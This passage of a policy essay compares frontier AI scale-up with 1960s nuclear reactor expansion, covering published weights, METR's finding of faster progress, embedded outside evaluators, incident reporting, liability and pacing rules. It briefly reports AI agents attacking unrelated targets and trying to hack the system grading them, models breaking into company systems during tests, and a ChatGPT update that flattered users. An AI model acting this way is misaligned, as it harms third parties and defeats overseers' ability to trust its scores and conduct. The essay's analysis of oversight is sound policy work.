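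The largest difference concerns published weights. A reactor accident begins in one place, and officials know where to send help and whom to evacuate. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them to any number of computers and remove the safeguards. The developer can't retrieve those copies by withdrawing the model from sale. Hatz reports that researchers who compare computer chips to uranium, because governments could control both, acknowledge that the spread of published weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

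The EU code exempts a model from the European Commission's security rules if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one. This makes sense for a single model, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. But one developer's decision to publish can exempt many other developers' models.

### Are the extreme cases too speculative?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, and forecasters have not shown that they can judge such rare events. Hatz similarly notes that several works in the review find no international agreement on AI's risks comparable to the agreement on nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

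Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the probabilities. The invented figures in the table above could be wrong by any amount, and a regulator who set a margin from them would only be hiding a guess. Somebody can also always imagine a worse scenario, so a rule that covered every imaginable catastrophe would stop all development.

The early AEC kept a reactor out of Chicago without needing to know the probability of an accident. Its advisers asked how much harm a release would do and whether a safer site was available. Regulators can ask the same about AI dangers that are already partly visible. Models have broken into real companies' systems during tests, which is reason enough to close the test network and check that it is closed, even without a theory about extinction. The case for expensive precautions is weaker when a danger depends on abilities that no model has shown.

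For those dangers, it makes more sense to choose precautions that developers can later relax. The EU code's two examples are expanding access to a model gradually and not publishing its weights at first. If the fears prove mistaken, users and outside researchers will have lost some time. That delay is a real loss for the researchers, because published weights let them study a model freely. But the developer can still publish the weights a year later, and it cannot take them back once they are published.

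## Whether frontier AI is scaling up too soon

In the 1960s, US utilities ordered dozens of large reactors before the first had begun commercial operation. AI developers have one advantage over those utilities, because they can study a model as soon as they finish training it. But they usually start the next one within months, and companies commit money to data centers well before anyone knows what the models trained there will do.

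### How fast AI is growing

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to set a model's weights. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grows by the same factor in 12 to 14 months as the largest reactors did in seven years. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4 (2023) took nearly seventy times as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020).

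| | Reactors in the 1960s | Frontier AI | How good the comparison is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in size | About fivefold in seven years (electrical output) | Four- to fivefold a year (training compute) | Loose: compute does not measure danger |
| Time between steps | Three or four years from the first 500-megawatt orders to the first 1,000-megawatt ones | About three months between Anthropic's top models in 2025 | Loose: many AI releases are small improvements |
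| Experience before the next step | None with large plants | Weeks or months with the previous model | Fairly close |
| People within reach | About 2 million within 50 miles of Three Mile Island | 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025 | Very loose: users and neighbors face different dangers |
| Money committed | Roughly $50 billion in today's money for the orders of 1966 and 1967 | Roughly $400 billion of capital spending in 2025 by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | Loose: some of the AI spending serves other purposes |

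The reactor spending figure assumes that every plant cost as little per kilowatt as Oyster Creek, which is too low.

The first row is the most misleading, because a reactor's fission products grow in proportion to its power, but no such rule links compute to harm. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's average error in predicting text falls in inverse proportion to roughly the twentieth root of compute. Five times the compute cuts the error by only about 8 percent, and nobody can calculate how much dangerous ability that reduction brings.

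METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tried to measure capability more directly. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on a combined benchmark had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. Progress has probably accelerated, but the size of the increase is much less clear.

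### Why it may be too soon

Some errors may appear only at a new scale. Like reactor designers, AI developers rely on extrapolation, which works very well for some purposes. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's average error from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. But it also reported that earlier models had done worse on one reasoning test as they grew larger, and that GPT-4 reversed the trend. That surprise was an improvement, but a dangerous ability could appear just as unexpectedly.

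In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. One was that AI had begun to speed up development of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

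The date is a personal judgment, but OpenAI's agents did behave this way. Much of this behavior depended on many agents working together, so tests of a single agent could easily miss it.

The people who check the models are also falling behind. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff a little over eleven weeks. If capabilities are improving twice as fast as before, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about five months. Companies can reassign their own staff more quickly. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 Anthropic staff are moving to safety work. That helps, although they still work for the company whose models they are checking.

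Sunk investment is a weaker reason to worry about scaling up too soon with AI than it was with reactors. Collingridge worried about technologies that become too expensive to change, and a half-built reactor can only become a reactor. A data center built to train models can instead run existing ones for paying customers, so a pause in training would not leave it idle. But its owners may have borrowed against the profits they expect from better models, and chips lose value within a few years, so the owners would have a strong incentive to resume training early.

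### Can developers correct mistakes as they go?

Developers reply that software is easy to fix. Ordinary faults in AI models do often meet both conditions for trial and error, since the harm is bearable and feedback comes fairly quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company's tests had looked good, but users noticed the problem at once. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, faster than any reactor owner could correct a design error.

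A model is harder to withdraw once people depend on it. When OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought one of them back for subscribers within days. Withdrawing a model also limits only further harm and does not undo the harm it has already caused.

Gradual release can make the first mistakes smaller. In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months. It looked for misuse before each release and found little. This was trial and error, and the model was weak enough that a mistake would have done limited harm.

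Having many users helps developers find faults that are rare in any one conversation. It helps much less with catastrophes, because the rate that matters is the number per year. By the formula for reactors, three months without a catastrophe rules out only rates above 12 a year, however many people used the model. The record then has to start over for a much more capable successor.

Public release also comes too late to reveal some errors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A developer may use its newest model internally for weeks or months before selling it. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) adds that institutions usually learn to handle emergencies by going through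 them. Learning this way becomes unacceptable as the potential harm grows and the time to respond shrinks.

A third reply is that rivals will not wait. This may be true, but it does not make mistakes milder or easier to notice. It is a claim about what developers would lose by waiting. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the leading US developers, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of a lead that long.

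Some of that time might not be lost. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. This is plausible while the United States leads, but Chinese developers could still advance through their own research.

The last reply is that too much caution also leads to deaths. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, so building coal plants instead of reactors did harm. AI could also save lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

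That is a good reason to keep delays short, but it does not show that the mistakes would be bearable. Caution was also not the only reason nuclear power stagnated. Utilities canceled every US reactor they ordered after 1973, many because costs had risen and demand was growing more slowly than forecast. Critics of a pause can still point out that nuclear requirements kept growing because nobody could prove a plant safe enough, and a temporary limit on AI could last for the same reason.

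Together, these replies make a good case for continuing to release models in small steps. They make a much weaker case for using a new and poorly understood model inside a company to build the next one. Mistakes there could spread to later models, and the public would not be able to notice them.

### Incident reports and industry bodies

People can learn from mistakes only if they hear about them. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most of the law's definition of such an incident depends on death, injury or a catastrophe. The intrusions of 2026 hurt nobody, so the companies probably did not have to report them under SB 53. The EU's code of practice is better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to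 report them.

In 2025, Just Security, a law and policy website, published a call for a central federal reporting system. US aviation shows what such a system could do. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, controllers and others. The aviation regulator generally does not penalize an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else saw, which a rule based on injuries leaves out.

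*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) compares AI industry bodies with those in aviation and nuclear power, and concludes that voluntary efforts can do important work. The main AI industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations went further by sending teams to inspect and rate its members' plants.

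That would be harder in AI. Most utilities served separate areas, so they lost little by showing each other how they ran their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn something worth billions. The nuclear institute also worked alongside a regulator that could shut a plant down. Amodei notes that some agreements among companies to slow down would be legally difficult without government support.

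Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans for when prevention has failed. A government body would describe possible crises, and developers, cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure would file their plans for each one. They might also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act. The registry could reveal, for example, that two companies each expected the other to shut something down. Companies have reason to resist, because a specific promise costs money now and limits their freedom later, while most of the benefits go to others.

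### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators that don't belong to a competitor can study models before release. METR tried this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the results.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement in October, with "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information.

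That power has already affected one report. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of the assessment, but outsiders still have to trust METR. In the spring report, by contrast, METR said companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted.

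OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four outside groups, each with a limited task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the safeguards on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly what limited its work. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which it cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
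- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from scores.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the group says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.
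- Goodfire analyzes what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety group, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Both of OpenAI's points are fair, but access to internal messages matters because the warning that might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident was in an internal memo at Babcock & Wilcox.

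*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that METR has close social ties to AI company staff and too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people with legal authority to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has a legal right to keep inspectors at every plant.

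Gyges is right that the evaluators have no authority to stop anything, so the arrangement does not limit the damage from mistakes. But it does improve feedback about them. METR reported publicly that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled in speed, which outsiders could not have measured nearly as well.

### Liability, and the accident that stops everything

Liability law could give developers a financial reason to be careful. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a system based on nuclear law for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Only the developer would be liable, so victims would not have to work out which of many companies to sue. Liability would be capped, and developers would have to insure against it.

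A company cannot pay more than it owns, so without insurance, the threat of an enormous bill deters it little more than the threat of an ordinary bankruptcy. Compulsory insurance addresses this problem. Trout also expects insurers to study the risks, monitor their customers and press for stricter rules.

Insurers would first have to set a price. In the previous section's invented risk estimate for cyberattack tests, the chance of a catastrophe ranged from one in 10 million to one in 1,000 a year. The fair premium for $10 billion of cover would then be from $1,000 to $10 million a year. Competition would make underpricing more likely, because the insurer that most underestimates the danger offers the lowest price and wins the business. If the cap did not rise with the possible harm, as in the original Price-Anderson Act, developers would also pay nothing extra for the most dangerous models.

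A later change to the nuclear law seems more useful as a model for AI. Since 1975, the law has required the owners of all large reactors to help pay if an accident at any one plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers. A similar rule for AI would give each developer a reason to care how carefully the others worked.

Developers might already have such a reason if one bad accident could halt the whole industry, as the Just Security essay warned. It cited statistical work linking the Three Mile Island accident to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. It also said that countries were over 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl.

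These figures probably overstate how much the accidents were to blame. American reactor orders had collapsed before 1979, and France went on building reactors. Other industries have also survived disasters. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, US regulators grounded that model for twenty months, while other airliners kept flying. Governments might find it politically hard to switch off AI models that hundreds of millions of people use. Stopping the training of new ones would be easier, since only a few companies train frontier models. An accident could therefore halt the scale-up without ending the industry.

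### Rules for the pace

In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy tied testing partly to the size of each scaling step. The company had to retest a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts better training methods, and at least every three months. More recent proposals deal mainly with time, computing power or risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible law for frontier developers, and Lifland and colleagues offer several alternatives.

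| Rule | Who proposes it | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one | Amodei | Slower research |
| Let government or licensed testers block training and releases | Amodei | Delays, and many more skilled testers |
| Use only models that finished training about nine months ago for AI research | Lifland and colleagues | Much of the speedup from the newest models |
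| Spend at least 70 percent of compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety work that the company publishes | Lifland and colleagues | All but 5 percent of the compute for making models more capable |
| Keep a company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe below a limit, such as 1 percent a month | Lifland and colleagues | Long preparation, and reliance on auditors' judgment |

Lifland and colleagues would start with a temporary pause if dangerous abilities seemed close. They call their ideas tentative.

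Anthropic has begun a mild version of the first rule, with a 14-day wait. It has also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused general releases of new advanced models. Parekh notes that Anthropic describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

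The company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against the idea that investors punish any developer that slows down.

Fourteen days is too short to learn much. METR would have completed less than a fifth of its eleven-week assessment in that time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow roughly one such assessment. The first of Anthropic's intrusions went unnoticed for about seven months, so even 90 days would have been too short to catch it, though a nine-month lag would have been long enough.

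The compute quotas would change the business more. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $2 billion went to running models for users. Under the 70 percent rule, OpenAI would have had to more than double the share that went to users. An auditor can check such a quota fairly easily, but a company could still make rapid progress by using its remaining compute more efficiently, so Lifland and colleagues would also measure capabilities and adjust the quotas.

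Limiting risk is the right goal, but the example limit of 1 percent a month is far too loose, because it adds up to more than 11 percent a year for each company. Nobody can measure the risk well enough to enforce a much stricter limit, so for now the limit would depend on whose guess the government accepted.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Leading companies that set the pace could choose one that protected their lead. A legal waiting period would deal with part of this objection, but a fixed period ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. A better rule would require a finished outside assessment before each large step, much as the EBR-II engineers checked their results before raising the power. Because this would let a handful of evaluators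 hold up companies that spend billions of dollars a year, the evaluators would first need many more people and firm legal protection.
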